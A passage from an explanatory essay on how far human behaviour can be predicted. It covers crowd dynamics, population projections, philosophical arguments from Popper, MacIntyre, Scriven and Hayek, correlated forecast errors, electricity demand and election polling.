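The step about decision rules is the weakest. Weather services start from the laws of physics, whereas Farmer and Foley admit that modellers often choose rules by common sense and guesswork. Kertész and colleagues note that many settings of a model can reproduce the same known facts, so a good match with the past does not show that the rules are right. Arnold Kling, the economist who reviewed the book for Econlib, objects that outsiders cannot easily reproduce the results of a large simulation, and he considers such models still far from reliable guides for policy.

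Farmer promises less precision than the comparison with physics might suggest. He and Foley thought useful forecasts of the real economy might be possible in principle, but called the goal "ambitious". They put more weight on comparing policies, such as tax cuts and public spending. If the economy is chaotic, as Farmer believes, even an excellent simulation can forecast it only a limited time ahead. He says that nobody can predict what the next inventions will be, though forecasters can often predict how fast an existing technology will improve. He expects more financial crashes but does not say when. He hopes eventually for a tool that, like a route-planning app, is usually right and occasionally wrong.

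He does claim some close forecasts. His group predicted that the British economy would shrink by 21.5% in the second quarter of 2020, and the eventual figure was 22.1%. The simulation tracked whether each industry had enough workers, supplies and customers to keep producing during lockdown. As he explained on Mindscape, it contained no people making decisions. The forecast succeeded when government orders determined much of what people could do, and the group warned that its model, which had no prices, might fail once inflation became a concern.

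### A dense crowd as a physical medium

Physical constraints are even stronger in a packed crowd. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025), Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the opening ceremony of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. More than 5,000 people gather for it each year in a square about 50 metres long and 20 metres wide. The researchers measured the crowd's density and the speed and direction of its flow, as they might for a liquid.

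About half an hour before the opening, the density reached 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre. Groups of hundreds of people then began to move together in circles. Each circuit took about 18 seconds, far longer than any movement of a single body, and no music or signal set the pace. The average density kept rising to almost six people per square metre.

Gu and colleagues explained the motion with two equations:

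∂*v*/∂*t* = −*γv* + *p* − *ku*

∂*p*/∂*t* = −*γ*ₚ*p* + *γ*ₚ*βv* − *α*(*p* × *v*) × *p*

*v* is the crowd's velocity, *u* is how far it has moved from its resting position, and *p* is the forward push that people get from the ground. The remaining letters are constants. The first equation is Newton's second law. Friction slows the crowd (−*γv*), the push drives it (*p*), and the walls and packed bodies force it back (−*ku*). In the second equation, the push fades (−*γ*ₚ*p*), grows in the direction the crowd is moving (*γ*ₚ*βv*), and turns away from that direction (the last term).

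If *β* is small, friction and confinement stop any movement. Above a critical value of *β*, a small movement strengthens the push, which strengthens the movement. The last term keeps rotating the push, and the velocity follows it, so the crowd moves in circles. The equations allow clockwise and anticlockwise motion equally, and the footage shows both about equally often. The researchers derived the equations from the conservation of momentum and from symmetry, without assuming anything about what people want.

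The model also implies that a crowd in a narrower space circles faster, because the time for one circuit is proportional to the width. After the opening, security staff split the crowd in two, and each half circled faster, as the model implied. By this rule, a crowd 23 metres wide that takes 18 seconds per circuit would take about 8 seconds if it were 10 metres wide. The same pattern appeared in videos of the 2010 Love Parade in Germany, where 21 people died in a crush. Gu and colleagues found that this crowd's motion was periodic, and therefore more predictable than the turbulence observers had described.

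The model works because people packed this tightly can hardly act on their own intentions. Their neighbours push them more than they push back, and the crowd moves as one mass. Denis Bartolo, one of the researchers, says in Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025) that these tools do not suit a group of five.

The precision is modest by the standards of physics. The critical density is uncertain by about 12% and the frequency of the circling by about 14%. The equations predict the general pattern of the motion, but not any one person's path or how many people will come.

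Physics Today also notes that the physical origin of the turning term is unclear. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. In its simulation, pedestrians repeatedly lose and regain their balance, and under some conditions the whole crowd begins to circle roughly once every 12 seconds. More footage would help test such explanations, but *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) reports that field studies are rare, partly because data from dense crowds are hard to collect.

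### Projections of world population

The United Nations has projected the world's population since the 1950s. In 1958 it projected 6.28 billion people for 2000. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared this with a later UN estimate of 6.06 billion and found an error of 3.6%. The book's review of past projections shows that the error depends heavily on what demographers project.

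| Projection | Years ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|
| World population in 2000, made in 1958 | 42 | 3.6% |
| World population in 2000, made in 1968 | 32 | 7% |
| Average country | 5 | under 5% |
| Average country | 30 | 17% |
| Countries of 100 million people or more | 20 | 4% |
| Countries of under 1 million people | 20 | 19% |
| Children under 5, Europe and Northern America | 15 | 12% too high |
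| People aged 80 and over, Europe and Northern America | 15 | 12% too low |

Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) finds that most projections of world population since 1968 were within 1–2% of the latest estimates and that none was off by more than 5%. That maximum conflicts with the 7% in the table, perhaps partly because the UN has since revised its estimates of past populations.

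These projections work because next year's world population is this year's plus births minus deaths. Most people alive today will still be alive in three or four decades, and demographers know roughly how old they are. Hania Zlotnik, a demographer quoted by New Security Beat, pointed out that many of the people in the UN's projections for 2050 had already been born.

The errors fit this explanation. In projections for large regions, the number of people aged roughly 15 to 64 was usually within 2% of the later estimate. Demographers made their biggest errors in projecting the numbers of children, many of whom had not been born when the projection was made, and of the very old, whose numbers depend most on death rates. Projections for countries in the Middle East and North Africa were off by almost 25% on average after 25 years, partly because demographers did not foresee migration.

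Errors also grow more steadily than in weather forecasts. The average error for a country rises by about 2.5 percentage points for every five years added to the projection, whereas small errors in a chaotic system keep doubling. Errors for different countries partly cancel out in the world total, but errors in the same direction do not. Every UN projection for 2000 that the National Research Council examined was too high, largely because birth rates in several countries fell faster than demographers expected.

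A simple extrapolation makes the 1958 projection look less impressive. World population was about 2.5 billion in 1950 and 2.9 billion in 1958. Extending that growth rate to 2000 gives about 6.3 billion, almost the same as the UN's figure. Extending it to 2024 gives almost 10 billion, well above the actual 8.2 billion or so, because the method ignores falling birth rates.

Long-range projections remain uncertain. In 2019 the UN expected the world population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and keep growing. In 2022 it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN's 2024 revision puts the peak at about 10.3 billion, according to Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections* (2023, updated 2026).

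### Are these favourable cases?

Critics can object that crowds and population totals are unusually easy to predict. People at the San Fermín ceremony can hardly move of their own accord, and most of the people in a 20-year population projection are already alive. Shoppers have more freedom, and millions of households can put off buying a car in the same month if they all fear for their jobs.

Supporters can reply that physics also owes its most precise predictions to favourable conditions, such as a shielded cavity for an electron. We should therefore compare the conditions in each case, whether it involves people or particles. Human choice does not by itself rule out prediction. Demographers can project the world's population decades ahead even though couples decide whether to have children.

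The level of consumer spending is easy to predict because people pay rent, buy food and heat their homes every month, and the number of households changes slowly. Growth in spending is much harder to predict because shoppers can cut back within weeks. Population projections are more reliable for growth because births and deaths usually change gradually.

Kertész and colleagues answer the objection by asking researchers to state the conditions under which a regularity holds. This helps only if researchers do so in advance, because otherwise they can blame any failed forecast on changed conditions. The crowd study meets this standard, since anyone can measure whether a confined crowd has passed four people per square metre. A similar rule for consumer spending might specify how far unemployment can rise before a forecast no longer applies.

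## The case that it cannot

Several philosophers and scientists have argued that human behaviour would be unpredictable even with far better data and computers. Some of their arguments concern one person's choice, while others concern the course of history or the prices in a market. Even if one of these arguments is sound, it may not apply to a different kind of prediction, such as a forecast of next year's consumer spending.

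### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper, whose best-known idea is that a scientific theory must be open to disproof, published *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957. By historicism he meant the belief that scientists can discover laws of historical development and use them to foretell a society's future. His main target was the Marxist belief that capitalism must collapse. In the preface, which naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes at length, Popper claimed to have refuted historicism on purely logical grounds:

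1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that the future growth of knowledge cannot be predicted. Popper's reason for it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone in 1957 who could have explained how the internet would work would already have had knowledge that was supposed to come later. Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He gave a fuller argument in *The Open Universe* (1982) that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

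Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short version of Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has it now. That doesn't show how much of it there will be. Likewise, students don't know the answers to the questions they don't know, but that doesn't prove they will fail any exam questions. People can also foresee an invention in outline, as some did early in the twentieth century when they predicted television without knowing how to build a set. The Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse objected in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959) that historical conditions in turn shape the growth of knowledge. If so, a forecaster who understood those conditions might predict some of it.

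These replies weaken Popper's claim to have a logical proof, but his conclusion is still plausible for predictions over long periods. People have repeatedly made discoveries that nobody expected, and some changed how whole societies live.

He also wrote that he had ruled out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects events, and that economists could still test their theories by predicting that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". New knowledge matters little to a one-year spending forecast, because most of next year's spending will go on housing, food, health care and other things people already buy, and a discovery usually takes years to become a product. Suppose, improbably, that something nobody has yet thought of accounted for 0.5% of American consumer spending within a year, or about $100 billion. Households would pay for most of it by buying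 less of something else, because their incomes would hardly have changed. The forecast of total spending could still be accurate, but a forecast for each kind of product would not be.

Spending is much harder to forecast fifty years ahead, because incomes then will depend on inventions that make workers more productive. In *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, an essay on Popper, Petrusek (1991) argues that only the everyday, routine and repetitive side of social life is predictable. Much of consumer spending belongs to that side.

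### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, reached a broader conclusion. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) he argued that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events lack, so attempts at scientific explanation in the social sciences are bound to fail. He gave the best-known version in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (2007), a book that first came out in 1981. As The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* explains, he was attacking the authority of managers and officials who claim that social science enables them to steer society. He named four sources of systematic unpredictability:

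- **New concepts.** Nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because describing it well enough to predict it would have meant inventing it. This is close to Popper's argument.
- **Unmade decisions.** People who have not yet decided what to do cannot predict what they will decide. An outside observer might manage it, but the observer also has decisions still to make and cannot predict how those will affect the person observed.
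- **Games.** People often try to predict others who are trying to predict them. Unlike players in a textbook game, they also hide information, and they may be playing several games at once.
- **Pure contingency.** Trivial accidents can change great events. One of MacIntyre's examples is the cold that Napoleon had at Waterloo.

He concluded that social scientists will never have the kind of laws that would justify the managers' authority. He also argued that no one could create a wholly predictable society, and that an organisation that tried would become rigid and inefficient.

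MacIntyre thought that some human behaviour is predictable. He granted that people keep to timetables and coordinate with one another, that statistical regularities hold even where nobody knows their causes (people catch more colds in winter, for example), that the laws of nature constrain everyone, and that social life has some causal regularities, such as the effect of social class on schooling. He thought a good life needs enough predictability for people to make plans and enough unpredictability for their lives to be their own.

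His concessions cover much of consumer spending, from rent due on fixed dates to the rush in the shops before Christmas. The four sources also affect a national total less than they affect an individual. For instance, the argument from unmade decisions depends on the observer influencing the person observed, but a statistician has almost no influence on shoppers if few of them read the forecast. Games matter more when there are few players, such as two supermarket chains deciding whether to cut prices.

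Contingency is the most serious of the four for a spending forecast. Most accidents affect only a few people, but the pandemic of 2020 closed shops across whole countries. Farmer's group accurately forecast Britain's slump after the pandemic had begun, but nobody could have done so a year earlier. Accidents limit physical prediction too. Storms make tide tables less accurate, for example, though accidents almost never affect eclipse predictions.

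Other philosophers immediately contested MacIntyre's 1972 argument. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, pointed out that if MacIntyre were right there could be no social science at all, and rejected his position. Charles Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the argument but thought that it did not need to appeal to unpredictability. He explained that many human events depend on how the people involved interpret themselves. Whether a street protest is the start of a revolution, for example, depends partly on what the protesters think they are doing. Such interpretations matter a great deal to a historian but less to a statistician adding up sales, who can count a purchase without knowing what it meant to the buyer.

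### A person set on defying prediction

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven tried to prove that some choices are unpredictable in principle. He imagined a predictor and a person who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, whom later writers called the avoider. Suppose that:

1. The avoider is free to choose any of several options and chooses rationally.
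2. The avoider values surprising the predictor more than the difference between the best option and the worst. If taking the train is worth $10 more to the avoider than taking the bus, surprising the predictor must be worth more than $10.
3. The avoider knows everything the predictor knows, and has time to work out what follows from it before choosing.

Scriven concluded that the predictor cannot infer the avoider's choice. If the predictor's information implied that the avoider would take the train, the avoider would work this out too and take the bus. The prediction would be false, so some of the information must have been false. Accurate information therefore cannot imply either choice. Reversing the answer and predicting the bus would also fail, because the avoider would work out the reversal as well.

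The proof holds even if the avoider's choice has a cause. Scriven thought that an observer might explain the choice completely afterwards, and that a suitably programmed computer could play the avoider. He compared his result to Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic. However much a predictor learns, some choices of an avoider who learns the same things will remain unpredictable.

The avoider could also pick at random, which works better the more options there are. Scriven's example is a missile attack on one of two cities. If the defenders put all their missiles around one city, they have a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. They guess the right city half the time, so their overall chance is 37.5%. If the attacker might strike any of five cities, their chance falls to 15%.

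The best reply came a year later, in David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson's *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They accepted that the avoider wins by copying the predictor's calculation, but pointed out that this requires both of them to be able to finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, and the avoider has to calculate what the predictor will predict. Each calculation has to include the other, so the more work either does, the more the other must do.

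Suppose, to simplify, that the predictor and the avoider can each finish only by doing more steps than the other. If the predictor does *p* steps and the avoider does *a* steps, the predictor needs *p* > *a* and the avoider needs *a* > *p*, so they cannot both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction can succeed. If only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess, but a more powerful predictor could have succeeded. Scriven had tacitly assumed that both can finish for some choice of *p* and *a*, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe this.

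Without that assumption, Scriven has shown only that for every predictor there could be an avoider who escapes, not that one avoider could escape every predictor. An avoider with no limit on calculation would escape them all, but if the predictor had no limit either, neither would ever finish. Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their reply refutes the claim about what is possible in principle, but the practical problem remains in poker, business and war, where opponents often have similar resources. Consumers, by contrast, rarely choose what to buy in order to prove a forecast wrong. A single rich person could falsify a forecast that was exact to the dollar, but changing total American consumer spending by even 0.1% in a year would take more than $20 billion.

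Scriven anticipated the objection that social scientists mostly study groups. He replied that they often study the effects of one person's decisions, or a few people's, on a great many others. A president who imposes tariffs can change what millions of households pay. That decision may be as hard to predict as any other individual choice, which would make a forecast of total spending uncertain too.

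### Hayek and the missing particulars

Hayek's obstacle was the scattered facts about a market that no observer can collect, not defiant individuals or unforeseen inventions. He developed the point in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964) and in his Nobel lecture, which borrows a distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver. In "unorganized complexity", such as the motion of gas molecules, a scientist can replace facts about each element with averages and frequencies. In "organized complexity", the result also depends on how the elements connect with one another. Hayek placed societies in the second group and reasoned in this way:

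1. Prices and wages depend on what each person in the market knows and on how those people are connected.
2. Where connections matter, statistics about the elements cannot replace information about each one.
3. No observer can collect all that information.
4. Economists therefore cannot predict particular prices and wages, only general features of the pattern they will form.

Friedrich Hayek illustrated the limits of prediction with a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. A spectator who knew the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict who would win. Nobody can know all that, so the result is beyond scientific prediction. But anyone who knows the rules can soon tell which game is being played and what kinds of moves to expect.

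Hayek took a middle position. He thought economists could make predictions that events might prove wrong, and he defended using algebra to describe how the parts of a market depend on one another, but he objected to filling in the equations with numbers nobody could know. He also complained that economists treated a factor as important because they could measure it. His example was the theory that governments could guarantee full employment by keeping total spending high enough. He thought it rested on a rough correlation that economists trusted because it was the only one they had figures for. Hayek himself blamed unemployment on wages and prices that had drifted out of line with demand in different industries. He admitted that this explanation gave no specific figures and called predictions of general patterns a "second best", but he preferred true but imperfect knowledge to a false show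 of exactness.

Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, finds a second difficulty in Hayek's writings besides the lack of data. The theory may be incomplete, in which case even someone with all the facts could not derive a full prediction from it. If Scheall is right, Hayek was too optimistic about what a computer could do with all the facts, and collecting every household's card records would not be enough.

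Critics can accept most of this argument and still question what it implies for totals. Hayek's second premise is about predicting particular events, whereas consumer spending is a sum across households. Whether averages are enough to predict that sum depends on how much households copy one another, or reduce one another's wages when they cut back. Hayek's argument cannot settle how strong these effects are, and he did not estimate how large the error would be.

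Organised complexity also occurs in physics. A storm depends on how warm and cold air are arranged, so weather services measure the air in many places. The comparison supports Hayek's view that the main obstacle is collecting the facts, but it also suggests that forecasters can make useful predictions with only some of them.

### Systems with no shortcut

Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues, in *More complex complexity*, call a system computationally irreducible if nobody can find its exact future state without working through all the states in between. In a forest, for example, each tree's growth depends on the shade and seeds of its neighbours, and their growth depends on it, so a scientist has to work through the changes one after another. Astronomers, by contrast, can work out the date of a distant eclipse without calculating everything that happens before it.

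They argue that this obstacle is greater for people than for matter:

1. A physical system with many interacting parts is probably irreducible, but the rules its parts follow and the states they can take are fixed.
2. In living systems, evolution changes both the rules and the possible states, and individuals of the same species respond differently to the same conditions.
3. People also imagine new possibilities and act on them.
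4. Forecasters of human societies must therefore give up more detail than physicists do for the same gain in predictability.

Feathers are one of their examples of the second step. Dinosaurs may first have used them to regulate body heat and only later to fly, and flight then opened new ways of living. Similarly, the internet made social networks and cloud computing possible, and each invention can lead people to think of new ones.

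Beckage and colleagues accept that irreducibility alone does not distinguish people from matter. Three bodies attracting one another by gravity can be irreducible. So can a large volume of gas, yet its pressure can be calculated from the average motion of its molecules. Beckage and colleagues call this kind of averaging coarse-graining, and say that it often makes irreducible systems predictable, though in less detail. Weather simulations also use averages over blocks of air. They must still calculate the days leading up to the forecast, but a computer can do this much faster than the weather unfolds.

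The case therefore depends on the last step, that averaging works less well for people. Beckage and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no measurements of it. However, a suitable total of human behaviour can be more predictable than a physical quantity that changes quickly, such as the temperature in Siberia. The UN's population projections, for example, have been fairly accurate a few years ahead, even though every couple could imagine and choose a different future.

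Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* takes the point about new possibilities further, arguing that forecasters cannot even attach meaningful probabilities to innovations. A forecaster can list the outcomes of a coin toss and give each a probability, but nobody can list all future goods and services, because people find uses for old products that their makers never thought of. This is a serious objection to forecasting what people will buy in 2075. It has less force against forecasting total spending, because the total will be some number of dollars whatever people buy, and a forecaster can give probabilities to ranges of that number. But if an innovation changes the total itself, past data would be a poor guide to those probabilities.

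### Which predictions the arguments rule out

| Argument | One person's choice | Long-run history | Next year's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper: new knowledge | Rules out predicting a discovery in detail | Rules out a complete forecast | Small effect |
| MacIntyre: unmade decisions | People cannot predict their own | Matters when leaders decide | Matters when a few powerful people decide |
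| MacIntyre: games | Often prevents confident prediction | Matters in wars and politics | Matters when a few large firms or governments compete |
| MacIntyre: contingency | Often decisive | Can be decisive | Decisive when an accident affects everyone at once |
| Scriven: defiance | Rules it out if the avoider can out-calculate the predictor | Matters through opposing leaders | Negligible for ordinary shoppers |
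| Hayek: missing particulars | Rules out exact prediction | Leaves only patterns | Limits precision if households' connections matter |
| Beckage and colleagues: no shortcut | Rules out exact shortcuts | New possibilities make averages unreliable | Leaves room for averages |

The arguments are strongest against detailed forecasts of history, because the effects of inventions, leaders' decisions and accidents add up over decades. They are also strong against predicting some individual choices, such as a poker player's bluff, but weaker against predicting habits. The phone data showed that most people's location on a weekday morning is easy to guess.

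None of them rules out a useful forecast of next year's total spending. Lohse (2024) similarly examines three arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle and finds that none succeeds when compared with what social scientists actually do.

That does not show that such forecasts can match the precision of physics. They could fall short for ordinary reasons, such as many households cutting their spending at once, or a change of policy altering the habits on which a model relies, as the economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976. How much error these add to a spending forecast has to be measured and cannot be worked out by logic alone.

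## Do individual differences cancel out in a large population?

The argument from steady totals, which goes back to Quetelet's counts of marriages and crimes, relies on people's differences mostly cancelling out. When one household buys a car this year and another puts it off, the total hardly changes. How well differences cancel depends less on the number of people than on how strongly the unpredictable parts of their behaviour are correlated.

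### The law of large numbers and its limit

According to the law of large numbers, the average of many independent results gets closer to its expected value as their number grows. Someone who tosses a fair coin 100 times will typically get between 45% and 55% heads. With a million tosses, the typical range narrows to between 49.95% and 50.05%, because the spread halves each time the number of tosses quadruples.

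The law of large numbers depends on the tosses being unrelated. If someone glued a million coins to one board, heads up, and tossed the board, the result would be as uncertain as a single toss. In real populations, people's behaviour is partly correlated, and a short calculation shows how much even a weak correlation matters.

Suppose each of *N* households spends an amount that differs from a forecaster's expectation. Let *s* be the standard deviation of these surprises, which is roughly their typical size. Let *r* be the average correlation between the surprises of any two households, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The variance of a total is the sum of one term for each household, *s*², and one for each ordered pair of different households, *rs*²:

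variance of total = *N* × *s*² + *N*(*N* − 1) × *rs*²

The average is the total divided by *N*, so its variance is the total's variance divided by *N*²:

variance of average = *s*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

As the number of households grows, the term divided by *N* shrinks toward zero but *r* stays the same, so the spread of the average cannot fall below *s* × √*r*.

The United States has about 130 million households. Suppose each household's spending typically differs from its forecast by 100% of average household spending, a deliberately large figure. If these errors are independent, total spending typically differs from its forecast by about 100% ÷ √130,000,000, or 0.009%, which is about $2 billion in a total of more than $20 trillion. If the correlation between any two households' errors is only 0.0001, the difference is about 1%, or more than $200 billion.

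| Households | Spread of the total if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.0001 | If *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 130 million | 0.009% | 1.0% | 10% |

If the correlation between households is 0.0001, a nation of 130 million households is no easier to predict than 10,000 independent households, and doubling its population would not help.

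Suppose an unexpected event moves every household's spending by about 1% in the same direction, while private events such as illnesses and windfalls change each household's spending by about 100%. The correlation between two households is then about 1%² ÷ 100%², or 0.0001, so anyone comparing them would think them unrelated. When the spending of millions of households is added together, the private events cancel out but the shared 1% remains. A forecast that misses it will be off by 1%, which is large compared with the usual growth in spending of 2% or 3% a year.

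The formula applies to forecast errors, not to spending itself. American households spend more in December, so their spending is strongly correlated, but forecasters expect the increase. Forecasters can remove a shared influence from the error if they learn about it in time.

### Why a gas is easier

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If they moved independently, their average energy would vary by only a few parts in a trillion. They do collide, but at ordinary temperatures and pressures one molecule's motion is related only to that of others very close by.

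Short-range links of this kind don't stop individual differences from cancelling out in a large population. If each member is correlated at a level *c* with *m* neighbours and with nobody else, the variance of the average is *s*² × (1 + *mc*)/*N*. This still shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, because *m* does not grow with it.

Suppose the unexpected part of each household's spending has a correlation of 0.5 with that of 100 relatives, friends and neighbours. The spread of national spending would then be about seven times (√51) as large as it would be if households were independent. That is still only 0.06% of the total, which would not ruin a spending forecast.

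News, prices, interest rates and taxes affect people across a whole country. A jump in the price of petrol reaches drivers nationwide within days. Large employers can freeze hiring in many cities at once, and workers who still have jobs may start saving in case they lose them. These influences reach more people in a larger population, so their effects do not average out as the population grows.

Gas molecules have shared influences too. Heating a container speeds up all its molecules, but a physicist can measure the temperature or hold it steady. Near a critical point, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears, correlations in a fluid extend over long distances, and its density varies so much from place to place that a clear fluid turns cloudy.

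Interactions between people can also make a total steadier. If some shoppers rush to buy a product and its price rises, others will buy less, and this negative correlation reduces the spread in total sales. Xu and colleagues note that interactions in a complex system can amplify a disturbance or weaken it. Data are needed to determine which effect is stronger in a particular population.

### Electricity demand

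Grid operators forecast total electricity demand well, even though people seem to switch appliances on and off haphazardly. CAISO's *Forecasting Forum* (2026), a presentation by the operator of California's grid, reports an average error of about 2.3% in the operator's day-ahead forecasts since 1 May 2026. The figure covers California and the neighbouring areas that share its day-ahead market. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had an error of 1.17% in its forecasts of hourly peak demand in November 2025, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error*.

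Customers' electricity demand is highly correlated, since millions of people turn on their air conditioning on the same hot afternoon. Forecasters still predict it well because the main shared influences are the weather, the hour and the day of the week. They know the hour and day exactly and can forecast tomorrow's temperature fairly accurately.

If customers' errors were independent, the total error would be much smaller than 2.3%. On a grid with 10 million customers, each typically off by 100% of average use, it would be about 0.03%. Most of the 2.3% must therefore come from errors that many customers share, perhaps because a temperature forecast was wrong for a whole region. Errors also rise in unusual conditions. PJM's forecast errors were relatively high during a winter storm in late January 2026, when peak demand was among its highest ever but forecasters had expected even more.

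Averaging can also fail when one customer is too big. CAISO separates ordinary demand, which follows the weather and the calendar, from large loads that do not, which can include single sites, such as data centres, that use as much power as a town. If a site using 5% of a grid's power shuts down without notice, changes in household demand will not reliably offset the drop, however many households there are. As such loads grow, models trained on earlier years, when demand was lower, also tend to forecast too little demand.

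CAISO deals with this by asking for information. A battery installation with a capacity of about 100 megawatts already sends its schedule in advance, and forecasters add it to their estimate. Spending forecasters need this kind of information less, because no household makes up a noticeable share of the national total. But they have nothing like a weather forecast for shoppers' fears and hopes.

### Election polls

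A pollster asks perhaps 800 people how they will vote and reports a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. This margin covers only the error that arises when a random sample happens to contain too many supporters of one candidate. That error would cancel out with more respondents.

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level election campaigns between 1998 and 2014 with the election results. The typical error in a candidate's share of the vote was 3.5 points, about twice what the stated margins of error implied. A 95% margin should include the result 95% of the time, but it did so for only 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

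Changes of mind late in the campaign don't seem to explain the gap, because the average error was about the same a month before the election as a week before. Most elections had several polls, so the researchers could check whether polls of the same race missed in the same direction, which would mean they shared an error. The average shared error was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. Simulated polls with no shared error and twice the usual random variation did not reproduce the pattern.

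Averaging polls reduces only the separate errors. In round numbers close to these, the shared error is 2 points and each poll's separate error is 3. One poll is typically off by √(4 + 9), or 3.6 points, the average of 10 polls by 2.2 points, and the average of 100 by 2.0. In states that voted for several offices, polling errors were also correlated across races, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.50 for pairs of offices.

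Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people and make similar assumptions about who will vote. The errors averaged about zero across all years and states, so a pollster couldn't correct for them by subtracting a known bias. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022), a later re-analysis, found that earlier estimates of the bias were too extreme by 10% for presidential elections and 25% for Senate elections, which still leaves most of the shared error.

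A huge sample does not solve the problem either. *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, discusses the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's 2018 explanation of why small random samples can beat enormous self-selected ones. In Meng's formula, the expected squared error is

*ρ*² × (1 − *f*)/*f* × *s*²

where *f* is the share of the population that answers, *s* is the spread of opinion and *ρ* is the correlation between answering and holding a particular opinion. Suppose 1% of voters answer, which would be more than a million Americans, and *ρ* is 0.005. The error is then the same as that of a random sample of about 400 people.

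Polls shared errors in the last three American presidential election years. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a report by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, measured errors in the margin between the two parties. Moving one point from one party to the other changes the margin by two points, so these errors look larger than errors in one candidate's share. The average size of the error was 3.3 points in 2024, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. On average, the polls overstated Democrats' margins by 2.7 points in 2024, 4.6 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2016. In the 2018 and 2022 midterm elections, errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, leaving averages of only 0.1 and 0.6 points.

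In the 2026 midterm elections the polls again shared a large error, but in the opposite direction from the presidential years. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, concluded that the polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' lead. In his preliminary figures, reported in *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), Democrats beat their polling averages by at least two points in 23 of 27 races for senator and governor. If the direction of each error were an independent coin toss, the chance of at least 23 of 27 favouring the same party would be about 1 in 3,200.

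*Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Democrats led the final national polling average for the House of Representatives by 8.9 points and were on track to win by roughly 13. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compares five pollsters in up to six close Senate races and finds average errors from 2.10 to 7.15 points. Every miss of more than five points understated the Democrats.

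The cause of the miss is still uncertain, but Morris (2026), who publishes his own polls, blames the models that pollsters use to estimate who is likely to vote. In his survey, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the 14 he projected for the final result. They had also backed Kamala Harris in 2024 by about the same margin as 2026 voters had. He argues that the sample included the right people, but that the models that relied most on past voting gave some of them the wrong weight. Rothschild suggests that pollsters may have caused part of the miss by correcting for earlier polls that underestimated support for Donald Trump.

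The AAPOR report suggests that individual unpredictability had little to do with such errors. Most people voted the same way in 2024 as in 2020, so pollsters who knew who would turn out, and how those people had voted before, could have predicted the result almost perfectly. The difficulty was that turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in those that had leaned towards Joe Biden. A shared shift in who votes can therefore make a forecast wrong even when few people change whom they support.

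### When people copy one another

Polls share errors mostly because pollsters make the same mistakes. In other cases, people's choices are correlated because they watch what others do. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in their 2006 Music Lab experiment. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod, 2009) describes the experiment's design and analyses its data.

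More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The experimenters randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

The eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, but they produced different hits. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th among independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another. A song's popularity in the worlds was only weakly related to its quality, as measured by the independent listeners' choices. When the experimenters made the download counts more prominent, the gap between hits and flops widened, and hits became harder to predict.

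Colbaugh and colleagues capture the effect in a simple model of a market with two songs, A and B. Each new visitor chooses A with probability

*P*(A) = *βπ* + (1 − *β*)*f*

where *π* is the probability of choosing A without any influence, *f* is A's current share of the downloads, and *β* is the weight that visitors give to their own taste. If *β* is 1, visitors ignore one another and A's share settles near *π*.

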